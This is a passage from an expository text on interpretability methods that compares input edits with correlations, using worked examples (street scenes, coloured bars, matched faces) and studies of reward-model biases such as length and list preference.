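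So a method based on observed examples can estimate an individual effect better than an edit when linked attributes are meant to change too, but LIBERTy doesn't establish that matching did better because of those links. The choice of method still depends on which effect the analyst wants. For the direct effect of gender on the woman with a bachelor's degree, the edit gives the correct answer of 1, while the comparison with men of all degrees is off by 2.1 points.

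## What an average of many edits shows and hides

An employer who scores thousands of CVs may care less about one woman's score than about how gender affects scores in general. An analyst can use editing to measure this too, by making the same edit to many CVs and averaging the changes in score.

Goyal and colleagues trained a classifier to tell women from men, using photographs of faces in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. For one face with glasses, the classifier gave a probability of 0.88 that the person was a woman. After an image generator removed the glasses, the probability fell to 0.40, so glasses had an effect of 0.48 on that prediction. Averaging such differences over all the test photographs gives a single figure for the classifier. One can also average over a smaller set, such as the photographs the classifier gets wrong.

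### Inputs with and without the attribute

The average edit effect depends on which inputs the analyst includes. Write X(1) for the version of an input that has the attribute and X(0) for the version that lacks it. Over all inputs, the average is

E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0))].

If the analyst includes only inputs that already have the attribute, the result is the average treatment effect on the treated:

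E[f(X(1)) − f(X(0)) | C = 1].

The same average over inputs with C = 0 is the effect on the untreated. The average over all inputs is the mean of the effects on the treated and the untreated, weighted by each group's share of the dataset.

The average effect of removing an attribute can differ from the average effect of adding it when the effect depends on something else about the input. Suppose the safety model still takes off 2 points for litter, but now also adds 1 point for greenery on clean streets only. Of the 50 green streets, 40 are clean, so removing their greenery lowers the score by an average of 0.8. Only 10 of the 50 bare streets are clean, so adding greenery to them raises the score by an average of 0.2. The average over all 100 streets is 0.5. Someone who wants to know how planting trees on bare streets would change the model's scores needs the average for bare streets, 0.2.

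The effect on the treated also has a simple relation to the gap in average scores:

gap = effect on the treated + (E[f(X(0)) | C = 1] − E[f(X(0)) | C = 0]).

The bracket is the difference between what the green streets would score without their greenery and what the bare streets score now. With this model, green streets average 5.4 and bare ones 3.4, a gap of 2.0. Without their greenery, the green streets would average 4.6, so greenery accounts for 0.8 of the gap. The other 1.2 comes from litter.

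Reber and colleagues found that the effects on the treated and the untreated can differ substantially for real reward models, for example for helpfulness. They note that human preferences are often asymmetric and suggest that reward models' preferences may be too. But if a model scores each answer separately, the difference between two answers' scores is the same size whichever answer was the original. The two averages must therefore differ because the answers that start out helpful are unlike the others, or because the rewriter makes different errors when adding helpfulness than when removing it.

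### Partial dependence and marginal plots

Many attributes have more than two values. To study one of these, an analyst can set it to the same value v in every input, average the predictions, and repeat for other values of v. The resulting curve is a *partial dependence plot*:

PD(v) = (1/n) × Σ f(v, zᵢ),

where zᵢ stands for everything else about input i. For a yes-or-no attribute, PD(1) − PD(0) is the average edit effect.

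In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each input instead. An *individual conditional expectation curve* plots f(v, zᵢ) for a single input as v changes. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves.

For each value of v, a *marginal plot* averages the predictions for the unedited inputs that have that value or one close to it. The table compares the three in the original hundred streets, where greenery has no effect.

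| Plot | Method | Bare | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual curves | Edit | 3 or 5, depending on litter | The same as when bare |
| Partial dependence | Edit | 4 | 4 |
| Marginal plot | Association | 3.4 | 4.6 |

The name "marginal plot" can be confusing. Apley (2016) warns in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* that some people, and at least one software package, use it for partial dependence plots.

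Apley compares the error in marginal plots to omitted-variable bias in regression. The textbook chapter *Accumulated Local Effects (ALE)* illustrates the error with a model that values houses by their number of rooms and ignores their floor area. If the model adds £50,000 per room, and houses of 30 square metres have one room while houses of 120 square metres have five, the marginal plot for floor area rises from £50,000 to £250,000. The partial dependence curve is correctly flat.

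However, the partial dependence calculation includes unrealistic inputs, such as five-room houses of 30 square metres. Apley's alternative, *accumulated local effects*, makes only small edits. The analyst takes houses of about 30 square metres, changes their size to 29 and then to 31, and averages the difference in prediction. The analyst repeats this for other sizes and adds up the averages. In this example the result is also flat, because each house keeps its number of rooms.

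In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, Zhao and Hastie point out that partial dependence has the same formula as Pearl's back-door adjustment, a way to estimate the effect of an action from observed data. Back-door adjustment compares cases that have the same confounder values, then averages the comparisons, weighting each by how common those values are in the population.

The shared formula doesn't make partial dependence a description of the world. Loftus, Bynum and Hansen (2023), in *Causal Dependence Plots*, simulated graduates' salaries, using equations in which richer parents mean better-funded schools. If P is parental income and F is school funding, then apart from random noise

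F = 2P³ and salary = F − P².

Raising P from 0 to 1 while holding F fixed lowers the salary by 1. Letting F rise as well adds 2, so the total effect is +1. Partial dependence holds F fixed, so it measures a direct effect. But when Loftus and colleagues trained a random forest on the simulated data, its partial dependence curve rose with parental income, although the true direct effect is negative. The curve correctly described what the forest had learned, which differed from the equations that produced the data.

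### When the effects cancel

Suppose a different safety model starts every scene at 5, adds 1 point for greenery by day and subtracts 1 point for it at night. Half of the 100 scenes are at night, and greenery is equally common by day and at night.

| | Score if green | Score if bare | Effect of greenery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 day scenes | 6 | 5 | +1 |
| 50 night scenes | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| All 100 scenes | 5 | 5 | 0 |

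Green and bare scenes both average 5, so the correlation between greenery and score is zero. Every edit changes the score by 1 point, but the increases and decreases cancel, so the average edit effect is also zero and the partial dependence curve is flat. Looking at green and bare scenes separately doesn't reveal these effects, since half of each group is at night.

The individual curves show this immediately, because half rise and half fall. An analyst can also find it without edits by comparing green and bare scenes separately for day and night, but must first think of time of day and label the scenes by it. With edits, the analyst sees that the effect varies before knowing why, and can then check which scenes gained points and which lost them.

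Goldstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model trained on a clinical trial for depression. The 156 patients had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, and the model predicted each patient's depression score after 15 weeks. Changing the treatment in the model's input did not change the predicted score on average, but the predicted effect for individual patients ranged from −3 to +3 points, almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

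To check that this variation wasn't an artifact of the model, they simulated data in which the difference between treatments was the same for everyone, trained new models on it, and hid the real plot among 19 simulated ones. The real plot was clearly recognisable, which would happen by chance only one time in 20. This is some evidence that the treatments work differently for different patients. But nobody observed the same patient under both treatments, and the model accounted for only about 40% of the variation in scores even among the patients in its training data.

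Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, call the loss of information from averaging different effects "aggregation bias". In their data on bicycle rentals, the hour of the day affects the predicted number of rentals differently on working days and days off, and the average curve represents neither well. They warn that an average can also hide a bias the model has learned from its training data.

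Individual curves also have practical limits. *VINE* (2019) points out that with many inputs the curves overlap and hide one another. Herbinger and colleagues add that the curves don't show which other attribute is responsible for the differences between them. Their software looks for that attribute by splitting the inputs into groups within which the curves are as similar as possible, then draws an average curve for each group. *Effector* (2024), by Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, describes another package for making these regional plots. For the street scenes, this method would give a rising line for day and a falling line for night, if the dataset records the time of day or something closely related to it.

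A simpler method is to average the absolute sizes of the edit effects. This gives 1 in the day-and-night example, but it exaggerates effects when the edits are imperfect. For example, rewriting twice with the rewriter that adds friendly closing lines at random gives an average size of 0.5 points, even though the intended attribute has no effect. Making the same edit several times on each input helps separate variation between inputs from variation caused by the editor, because differences between repeats come from the editor.

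### Generalising from a few edits

The opposite mistake is to edit a few inputs and assume the rest behave the same way. If an analyst picks three of the day-and-night scenes at random, there is about a one in four chance that all three are from the same time of day. All three edits would then move the prediction in the same direction, and the analyst could easily conclude that greenery always raises the prediction, or always lowers it.

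The number of inputs needed depends on how much the edit effect varies. If s is the standard deviation of the edit effects and n is the number of independently chosen inputs, the 95% margin of error for the average is about 1.96 × s/√n. For a margin of m, the analyst therefore needs about

n = (1.96 × s/m)².

In the day-and-night example s is 1, so a margin of 0.1 points requires about 385 scenes, and halving the margin would require four times as many. Tang and Law's 25 litter edits had a margin of about 0.44 points. Reducing it to 0.1 would require around 470 edits in total, if further edits varied as much. Ten edits of the same street would not count as ten independent inputs, because they mostly provide information about that street.

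Edits often need fewer inputs than correlations for the same precision, because each edited input is compared with its own original. In the original hundred streets, the greenery gap has a margin of error of about 0.3 points because the amount of litter varies between streets. Every greenery edit has zero effect, so the average effect has no sampling error.

These calculations assume that the analyst chose the inputs at random from the population of interest. If most of the available photographs were taken by day, the analyst would conclude that greenery raises the score even after thousands of edits. The formula would not reveal this sampling problem, because the edit effects would be similar.

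Choosing examples because they are striking is more misleading. Suppose an attribute has no effect, but imperfect editing adds random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Among 1,000 edited inputs, the largest apparent effect would typically be about 1.6 points, and anyone shown only that input would think the attribute mattered a lot. Repeating the edit on the same input would usually reveal the error. But if an effect were real and unusual, such as that of grey hair on one of Penzel and Denzler's young faces, repeating the edit would not show that it was unusual.

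An average can also hide a rare effect. If an edit changes the score by 2 points in 1% of inputs and does nothing in the others, the average effect is 0.02 points. An analyst would need to edit about 300 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one where the score changes.

### Summaries that lead back to single images

Cohen and colleagues are interested in such cases, because a classifier may rely on a misleading attribute in only a handful of images. They call their method, which runs faces edited for one classifier through others, *counterfactual alignment*. For each image, they calculate

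relative change = (change in the other classifier's output) / (change in the first classifier's output).

A relative change of 1 means that both outputs change equally, 0 means that the other output stays the same, and −1 means that it changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Relative change was chosen over correlation because correlations sometimes gave false alarms. If one output falls gradually by 0.6 while another falls proportionally by 0.006, their correlation is perfect, but the relative change is only 0.01.

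Cohen and colleagues averaged the relative changes over 400 images for each attribute and compared the results with ordinary correlations. Being male and having a big nose were strongly correlated in both the training labels and the classifiers' predictions, but their average relative change was low. For pointy noses and smiling, the correlations were weak and the average relative change was high. The researchers conclude that the classifiers did not use the first association and had introduced the second.

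The second conclusion needs some caution because the face classifiers were identical except for their final layer, so an edit aimed at one could easily alter features that the others also used. A classifier may also respond to things other than what it is named for. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a cow classifier and a chicken classifier that both lower their outputs when they detect a beach. Changing the background would affect both outputs without changing either animal.

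The averages are most useful for deciding which relationships to examine more closely. When an average shows an unexpected relationship, a researcher can use the relative changes for single images to find the faces where it is strongest, then inspect the edited pictures. Cohen and colleagues chose two faces this way to examine the pointy-nose classifier.

One study used averages over many edits to compare two classifiers that tell waterbirds from land birds. In the training photographs, waterbirds usually appeared against water, so a classifier could learn to rely on the background. Over 4,097 test images, the average relative change in a separate water classifier's output was 0.35 for edits based on a standard model and 0.25 for edits based on a model trained with a method meant to reduce this reliance. The second model also classified the birds much better. In one photograph of a mallard,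 the edit that lowered the second model's output shrank the bird's nostrils, which suggested that the model also used nostril size, an attribute the averages had not covered.

When the same training method was applied to a classifier for blond hair, the average relative change for a classifier of men went from −0.052 to 0.025 over 1,024 photographs. Both averages are close to zero, but each could come from small changes for nearly every photograph or from large changes in opposite directions that mostly cancel out. The relative changes for individual photographs would show which happened.

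## Studies that applied both methods to the same model

Several research groups have applied both methods to the same model and compared the results. One early comparison used pictures simple enough to edit perfectly.

### Coloured bars

In 2019, Goyal and colleagues drew images of single bars, each horizontal or vertical and red or green. They trained a small network to tell the horizontal bars from the vertical ones. Colour had nothing to do with the task, but in one dataset 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green.

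The researchers had drawn the bars themselves, so they could recolour one without changing its position or width. Recolouring did not change the network's predictions, so the average edit effect of colour was zero. With enough training images, the network had learned to ignore colour. They then applied TCAV, an existing method for measuring how much an attribute matters to a class. Colour scored 1.0, the highest possible.

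TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, works on the network's internal variables. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called activations. The analyst collects images with and without an attribute and finds the direction, v, that leads from the activations of one group to those of the other. For each image in a class, the analyst then calculates whether a small step along v would raise the network's output for that class. The score is the share of images for which it would:

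TCAV score = share of images x in the class with ∇h(a(x)) · v > 0.

Here a(x) stands for the activations, and h for the rest of the network, which turns them into the output for the class.

Goyal and colleagues suggest that the correlation between colour and orientation made TCAV's scores misleading. This could happen even in a simplified network that stores two numbers for each image, one for orientation (1 for horizontal, −1 for vertical) and one for colour (1 for red, −1 for green), and whose output for "horizontal" is just the first number. Suppose v is the difference between the average activations of red and green bars, one of several ways to choose it. When colour matches orientation 90% of the time, the orientation number averages 0.8 for red bars and −0.8 for green ones, so v is (1.6, 2). A step along v raises the output for every image, so the TCAV score is 1.0, even though the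 output doesn't depend on the colour number.

If colour and orientation are unrelated, v is (0, 2). A step along v then leaves the output unchanged, so the score is 0. The real network also scored 0 on a balanced dataset. Because the score counts how often the output rises and not by how much, even a slight tilt in v can produce a high score.

The researchers also varied how closely colour matched orientation. The table compares the average effect of the edit with the gap in average output between red and green bars. It also shows what that gap would be for a perfectly accurate network that ignored colour, assuming equal numbers of horizontal and vertical bars.

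| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | Average edit effect | Gap in average output | Gap if the network ignored colour | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.96 |

The measured gaps are almost the same as those of a network that ignores colour. They result from the dataset's make-up and the network's accuracy, so they reveal little about whether the network used colour. The edits show that it did in every dataset here except the first.

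Results for photographs were similar. Goyal and colleagues pasted an object, such as a dog, into 60% of bathroom pictures and 40% of shower pictures. The edit effect of the object was 0.13, the gap in averages was 0.23 and the TCAV score was 0.72. They chose two kinds of room that are easy to confuse because the networks tended to ignore the object when the classes were easy to tell apart.

Most attributes are much harder to edit than the colour of a drawn bar, so the researchers also tested edits made by a trained image generator. On the dataset in the last row of the table, the correct effect was 0.39. Comparing each original image with a generated counterpart gave 0.04, and the gap in averages was slightly closer, at 0.69. Comparing two generated images was much more accurate, at 0.44. This may help for the same reason as rewriting a text twice, since both images then contain the generator's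 flaws.

### Matched faces

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, and found far more errors for dark-skinned women than for any other group. In 2020, Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers of their own and saw the same pattern on a copy of that benchmark. They then used edited faces to test whether skin colour was responsible.

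People labelled 5,000 random faces from StyleGAN2, a newer version of the StyleGAN image generator, and the researchers fitted linear models to find the direction in the generator's internal space that changed each attribute. At first, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine. The researchers then adjusted each direction so that moving along it did not change the linear models' predictions for the other attributes.

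To make a matched set, they started with a random face and moved it to a point that was neutral for skin colour, hair length and gender. From there they generated all eight combinations of light or dark skin, short or medium-length hair, and male or female appearance. They made 1,000 such sets, or 8,000 faces.

People then labelled every face, and their labels replaced the generator's intended values. If the generator was meant to produce a woman but people saw a man, the face counted as a man. The researchers removed faces that looked fake or ambiguous, then removed children and teenagers to match the parliamentary portraits, which left 5,335 faces. They used a logistic regression with 17 yes-or-no variables to predict each classifier's errors, which let them adjust for remaining differences between the edited faces, such as make-up.

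Analysis of the portraits had suggested that gender and skin colour were sources of error. In the edited faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, but gender, hair length, age and facial hair appeared to be sources of error. Make-up was also significant in the regression.

Balakrishnan and colleagues attribute the disagreement to hair length. Almost none of the light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, and the classifiers made more mistakes on women with short hair. Suppose a classifier misjudges 20% of short-haired women and 2% of long-haired women, whatever their skin colour. If 80% of the dark-skinned women and 5% of the light-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are 16.4% and 2.9%. Darkening the skin in the photographs would not change these error rates, even though comparing the two groups would suggest that skin colour has a large effect.

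The two explanations lead to different remedies. An engineer who blamed skin colour would add more dark-skinned women to the training data. An engineer who relied on the edited faces would instead add short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, and more children and teenagers.

Some of the study's edits changed more than the intended attribute. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which may explain why longer hair did not lead to more errors for men. The generator also tended to add earrings, which nobody had labelled, when it turned a dark-skinned man into a dark-skinned woman. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, the earrings would have made dark-skinned women easier to classify and could have hidden a real effect of skin colour.

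The generator was also trained on photographs that overrepresented white faces, so its dark-skinned faces may have been less realistic or less varied. The researchers tested their own classifiers, so the result doesn't establish why the commercial ones failed. But it does show that the gap in the portraits is weak evidence that skin colour itself causes the errors.

Lamsaf, Cascone and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis for Synthetic Face Detection*, show how much such results can depend on the image generator. They tested five programs that detect computer-generated faces. They had two generators, StyleGAN and Stable Diffusion, each produce four faces for each of 46,656 combinations of attributes. For each attribute, they compared how often a program detected the fakes with and without that attribute, holding the others fixed, and averaged the differences.

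Every program was significantly better or worse at detecting faces with certain attributes. But two, UIA-ViT and CapsuleNet, had significant differences for 15 or more attributes on the StyleGAN faces and for none on the Stable Diffusion faces. Researchers who used only one generator could have concluded that these two programs were heavily biased or not biased at all, depending on which one they used.

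The generator also affected the apparent cause of the bias. Across attributes, the correlation between the Xception detector's bias and the attribute's frequency in its training data was 0.03 with StyleGAN faces and −0.93 with Stable Diffusion faces. Some requested combinations were also contradictory, such as a bald person with blond hair, so it isn't clear what a generator should draw for them.

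### Public reward models

Reber and colleagues compared the two methods on several of the highest-ranked public reward models. They used film reviews, answers from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, and assistant answers that people had rated for helpfulness and other qualities. They estimated edit effects with RATE, which rewrites each text twice so that unintended changes tend to cancel.

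Across the models, comparing average rewards gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, but smaller effects for sentiment. Something else about the positive reviews may have lowered their rewards, hiding part of the effect of their tone.

The result for helpfulness is harder to interpret than the others. Helpful answers are usually also correct, and a rewriter told to change only helpfulness may leave the facts alone. The estimate from double rewrites would then exclude any reward for being correct, while the difference in averages would include it. Which estimate is better depends on whether being correct counts as part of being helpful.

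The paper prints eight randomly chosen forum answers, four labelled long and four labelled short, with the reward that a model called ArmoRM gave each one. Eight answers are far too few to estimate the effect of length, but they show how the two methods give different results.

| Comparison | Average reward for long minus short | How often the longer version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Original long answers with original short ones | 0.014 | – |
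| Each original with one rewrite | 0.019 | 8 of 8 |
| Each rewrite with its own rewrite | 0.002 | 5 of 8 |

Unintended changes probably account for much of the single-rewrite difference, as in the Task Rabbit example. For instance, one longer rewrite also tidied a list, and most of the increase in reward remained after GPT-4o shortened the text again.

The choice of method also changes how successful an attempt to fix a reward model seems. The company NCSOFT designed a model to correct several suspected biases in an earlier one, FsfairX, including a preference for long answers. Average rewards suggested that this preference had shrunk considerably, while the double rewrites suggested a smaller improvement and that the new model might penalise complexity. If much of the original correlation between length and reward didn't come from length itself, a developer can reduce that correlation without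 making the model much less sensitive to length.

### Rewritten answers and human votes

Editing an attribute shows how a reward model responds to it, but not whether people respond the same way. To test this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) collected human votes on rewritten answers. It studied five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, excessive agreement with the user).

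For each attribute, the researchers had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. Following RATE, GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to strengthen the attribute, and rewrote that version to weaken the attribute. Three people compared the two rewritten versions, and their majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers also scored the pairs with four reward models and had three general-purpose language models judge them.

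The models preferred the more verbose answer in 60.1% of pairs and the one with lists in 89.5%. Across all five attributes, they disagreed with the human majority 39.4% of the time. Reward models disagreed with it more than 50% of the time on jargon and vagueness but only about 15% of the time on lists, so people mostly shared the models' strong preference for lists.

The figure for verbosity is less decisive. With 100 questions, the 95% margin of error for a single model is about 10 percentage points, and averaging over several models doesn't help much if the same questions are difficult for all of them. The edits also added information. In the paper's example, the short answer says that exercise improves heart health, and the verbose one adds that this means aerobic exercise for at least 30 minutes a day, which some readers would find useful.

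Bharadwaj and colleagues also report that, averaged over the five attributes, the difference in an attribute between two answers had a correlation of +0.36 with the reward model's preference and −0.12 with people's. The researchers calculated both correlations on the edited pairs, unlike the attribute-prediction correlations in earlier sections. The rewriter had decided which answer would have more of the attribute, so differences between writers or questions could not have produced the correlations.

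The +0.36 is therefore closer to an edit effect on a different scale. If every edit changed the attribute by the same amount and a model preferred the edited answer in a fraction p of pairs, the correlation would be 2p − 1, so a preference of 60.1% would give about 0.20.

For comparison, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs of unedited answers from the reward models' training data. People had chosen the answer with lists in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had them, and the answer with jargon in 54.4% of the pairs where only one had it. By the same formula, these shares give correlations of about 0.31 and 0.09 among such pairs. The paper shows the correlations for the full sample only in a graph. The correlations for length, vagueness and sycophancy were close to the human correlations on the edited pairs. People's preference for lists was considerably stronger on the edited pairs,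 and their preference for jargon was weaker.

The result for jargon is consistent with confounding. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with expertise, which people value, but editing jargon into an answer adds the terms without the expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues offer the related explanation that an attribute is more noticeable when little else differs between the answers.

The study correlates the attributes of unedited answers only with human choices, not with the reward models' scores. It therefore shows that these models respond to the edited attributes differently from people, but it can't show how far an ordinary correlation would have misled someone about the models.

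### Do reward models prefer long answers?

Many researchers have reported that reward models favour long answers, a problem they call length bias. Reber and colleagues concluded from their double rewrites that length bias "may actually be mainly an artifact" of naive evaluation. Papers from 2026 still report it and propose remedies.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) provide the most useful evidence in *One Bias After Another*, because they measured both correlations and the effects of rewriting on the same five reward models. They generated correct solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, and incorrect ones, averaging 184. They then had a language model lengthen the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the final answer. A reward model unaffected by length should score the correct solution higher than the incorrect one equally often before and after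 the rewrite.

The table compares these results with two correlations between reward and length. The first is over a general benchmark that mixes many questions. The second is the average of correlations measured separately for each of 512 questions, with 64 answers per question.

| Reward model | Correlation over mixed questions | Correlation within a question | Chose the correct solution when concise | Chose it when verbose |
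|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.61 | 0.17 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

Over mixed questions, length has a clear positive correlation with the predictions of all five models. Yet when the correct solution became longer, four of the five chose it less often. Only DeBERTa, the oldest, chose it more often, as the correlation would suggest. It could not distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about the same length, but usually chose the correct one once it was much longer.

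Mixing questions accounts for much of the difference between the two correlations. Suppose questions that call for an essay get long answers and high rewards, while questions that call for a single fact get short answers and low rewards. Length will then correlate with reward even if it makes no difference among answers to the same question. Fein and colleagues calculated both correlations for the same sets of 64 answers. The average size of the correlations was 0.32 with all questions mixed together and 0.10 within a question. The correlation within a question is more relevant to someone using a reward model to choose between answers to the same question.

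Fein and colleagues think the newer models overcorrect, because their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for verbosity. Alternatively, the rewriting may have made some solutions worse. They rewrote each solution only once, with a fairly small language model, and compared the result with an incorrect solution that they had not rewritten. If the longer versions contained new mistakes or clumsy explanations, a good reward model should score them lower. A double rewrite would have helped to tell these two possibilities apart.

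These results support the claim by Reber and colleagues that a correlation between length and reward is poor evidence that a model rewards length, but not the stronger conclusion that reward models are insensitive to length. DeBERTa probably rewards length, and some newer models may penalise it.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from using the same name for different measurements. RATE estimates the average change in reward, while Bharadwaj and colleagues report how often the model prefers the longer answer. Suppose padding an answer raises the reward by 0.1 in 60% of pairs and lowers it by 0.2 in the other 40%. The model prefers the padded answer in most pairs, but padding lowers the reward by 0.02 on average.

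In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) define a reward model's length bias differently, as the coefficient of length in the linear equation that best fits the model's rewards over a chosen dataset. They point out that this coefficient depends on the dataset as well as the model, and that removing it doesn't remove the causal contribution of length. A model can therefore have a length bias by this definition even when editing the length of responses shows no effect on their rewards.

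The edits also differ. Reber and colleagues told GPT-4o to make an answer longer or shorter and change nothing else, without specifying what to add. Fein and colleagues asked for more explanation, more detailed steps, extra context, and at least two to three times the length. RATE also treats length as a yes-or-no attribute. If its rewrites differ in length by less than the original long and short answers do, it will find a smaller effect than a comparison of averages would, even for a model whose score rises by the same amount with each extra word. No study here has applied all these measures to the same model and the same answers.

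In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model whose answers initially averaged 274 words. After training with an ordinary reward model, its answers averaged 331 words, and another language model judged more of them to be unnecessarily verbose. The average was 285 words when the researchers instead used a version of the reward model that they had edited to depend less on superficial attributes.

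This is good evidence that training with that reward model produces longer answers, which may be what a developer cares about most. But the reward model might be rewarding caveats or extra examples, which also make answers longer, rather than length itself. The edited version doesn't show which it rewards, because Liu and colleagues could combine corrections for several attributes.

The distinction matters when a developer tries to fix the problem. Lamparth and colleagues trained a language model with Skywork-Llama-8B, the last reward model in the table, and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every word fragment in an answer. The answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged. A developer who knew only this reward model's correlation of 0.27 with length might have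 thought the penalty was needed. The results on maths solutions suggest that the reward model already scores verbose answers lower, although it may score longer answers slightly higher within open-ended questions, where its correlation with length is 0.13.

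## Finding changes that would raise a score, and whether the real property follows

The methods described so far measure the effect of a chosen attribute on the output. A city planner often starts instead with a street that scores badly and wants to know what would raise its score.

A program can search for edits that raise the score. It proposes changes to the photograph, makes them, discards the ones that went wrong, scores the rest and ranks them by how much they raised the score. *From Pixels to Policy* (Elgendy and Mall, 2026) divides this work among several AI agents. One picks regions that could change. Another marks each region as free to edit, editable within certain rules, or off limits because it contains critical infrastructure. A third traces the region's outline, and a fourth repaints it. A language model checks whether the result looks realistic and follows the rules, and a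 separate model scores the images that pass. The system records every attempt and its change in score, which helps the next round avoid repeating failures.

Without such checks, the top-ranked image could show something no city would build, such as a block of houses in a shop's car park.

Ranking also favours edits that scored well by chance, just as picking out striking examples does. Making the top-ranked edit again from scratch and scoring the new version removes this bias. Repeating the edit doesn't help if the scoring model is wrong about an attribute, because the same mistake will raise the score every time.

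### The smallest change that reaches a target

The loan explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed also come from a search, but theirs looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen output. For an input x and a target output y′, the search solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term measures how far the new output is from the target, and the second measures how far the edited input x′ is from the original. The program raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target.

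The answer depends heavily on the distance d. For tables, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the columns, after dividing each change by how much its column typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ.

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of column k, the median distance between the column's values and their median. This formula tends to produce answers that change only a few columns, which makes them easier to explain to an applicant.

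Suppose a lender's model would approve an applicant if she earned £15,000 more or had one fewer credit card, and the explanation suggests the smaller change after dividing each by the attribute's median absolute deviation. If that deviation is £10,000 for income and 1 for cards, the income change has a size of 1.5 and the card change a size of 1, so the suggested change is to close a card. If incomes in the dataset varied twice as much, the income change would have a size of only 0.75, and the suggested change would be to earn more, even though the lending model is the same.

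The smallest change may therefore reveal little about a particular attribute. It includes only the attributes that reach the target with the least change, and can leave out others that also affect the output. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some explanations for black students changed their race, which showed that race affected those predictions. The explanations for white students did not, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this is not evidence that race was irrelevant. Someone would have to edit a white student's race and run the model again to find out whether race affected that student's prediction.

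The same input can also have several valid answers, and the search may find different ones depending on where it starts. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and suggest using the results as alternatives.

### Necessary and sufficient attributes

When several different changes would reverse a prediction, it is harder to say how much any one attribute mattered. Mothilal, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, use two measures:

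necessity = how often changing only this attribute changes the prediction

sufficiency = how often the prediction stays the same when this attribute is fixed and everything else varies.

Suppose a model passes a street only if it is both clean and well lit. A littered, dark street fails, and it still fails if someone only removes the litter or only repairs the lights. Each problem is sufficient for the failure, so neither is necessary. An analyst who made only single edits to this street could wrongly conclude that the model ignores both litter and lighting.

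Mothilal and colleagues used these measures to check LIME and SHAP, two popular methods for ranking features by importance. LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions around one input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. The researchers used a search program to look for one to eight different inputs that would reverse each prediction, and counted how many it found. In a credit dataset with 20 features, changing only one of the top three features produced less than half of the requested reversals, and often less than 30%. Changing the features outside the top three produced almost all of them. Holding a top-ranked feature fixed hardly ever prevented a reversal.

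The first comparison favours the lower-ranked features, because it compares changing one feature with changing 17. But changing the top three together did not always produce the requested reversal either.

An importance score may not show whether an edit would raise or lower the model's prediction. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) asked people whether increasing a feature would increase a model's prediction, with 20 participants in each version of the test. Those who saw LIME scores were right 69.4% of the time, compared with 41.4% of the time for those who saw SHAP scores and 48.6% for those who saw no explanation. A positive SHAP score means that the feature's current value contributed to a higher prediction, which doesn't imply that a larger value would raise it further. Anyone who can run the model can find out directly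 by changing the feature.

### Searching for the attributes themselves

These searches need a starting list of attributes. *Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) describes StylEx, an early system that finds its own. StylEx trains a StyleGAN image generator to reconstruct photographs, and penalises the generator whenever the classifier's output for the reconstruction differs from its output for the original. This pushes the generator to preserve details that affect the classifier's output.

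StylEx then changes the generator's internal numbers one at a time, in both directions, across many images. It selects the change that raises the output for a chosen class the most on average, sets aside the images it affected strongly, and repeats the search on the rest. People look at the edited images to work out what each number controls.

Lang and colleagues tested each classifier on 1,000 images. Changing up to ten of the discovered attributes reversed an age classifier's prediction for 94% of the images, but a cat-and-dog classifier's prediction for only 25%. For eye scans, the figure was 100%. It fell to zero when they trained the generator without the classifier, because the generator then produced only scans that the classifier classified as healthy.

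The most influential attributes for one face were different from those with the largest average effects. For one leaf, three changes each had a small effect on a plant disease classifier, but together they reversed its prediction.

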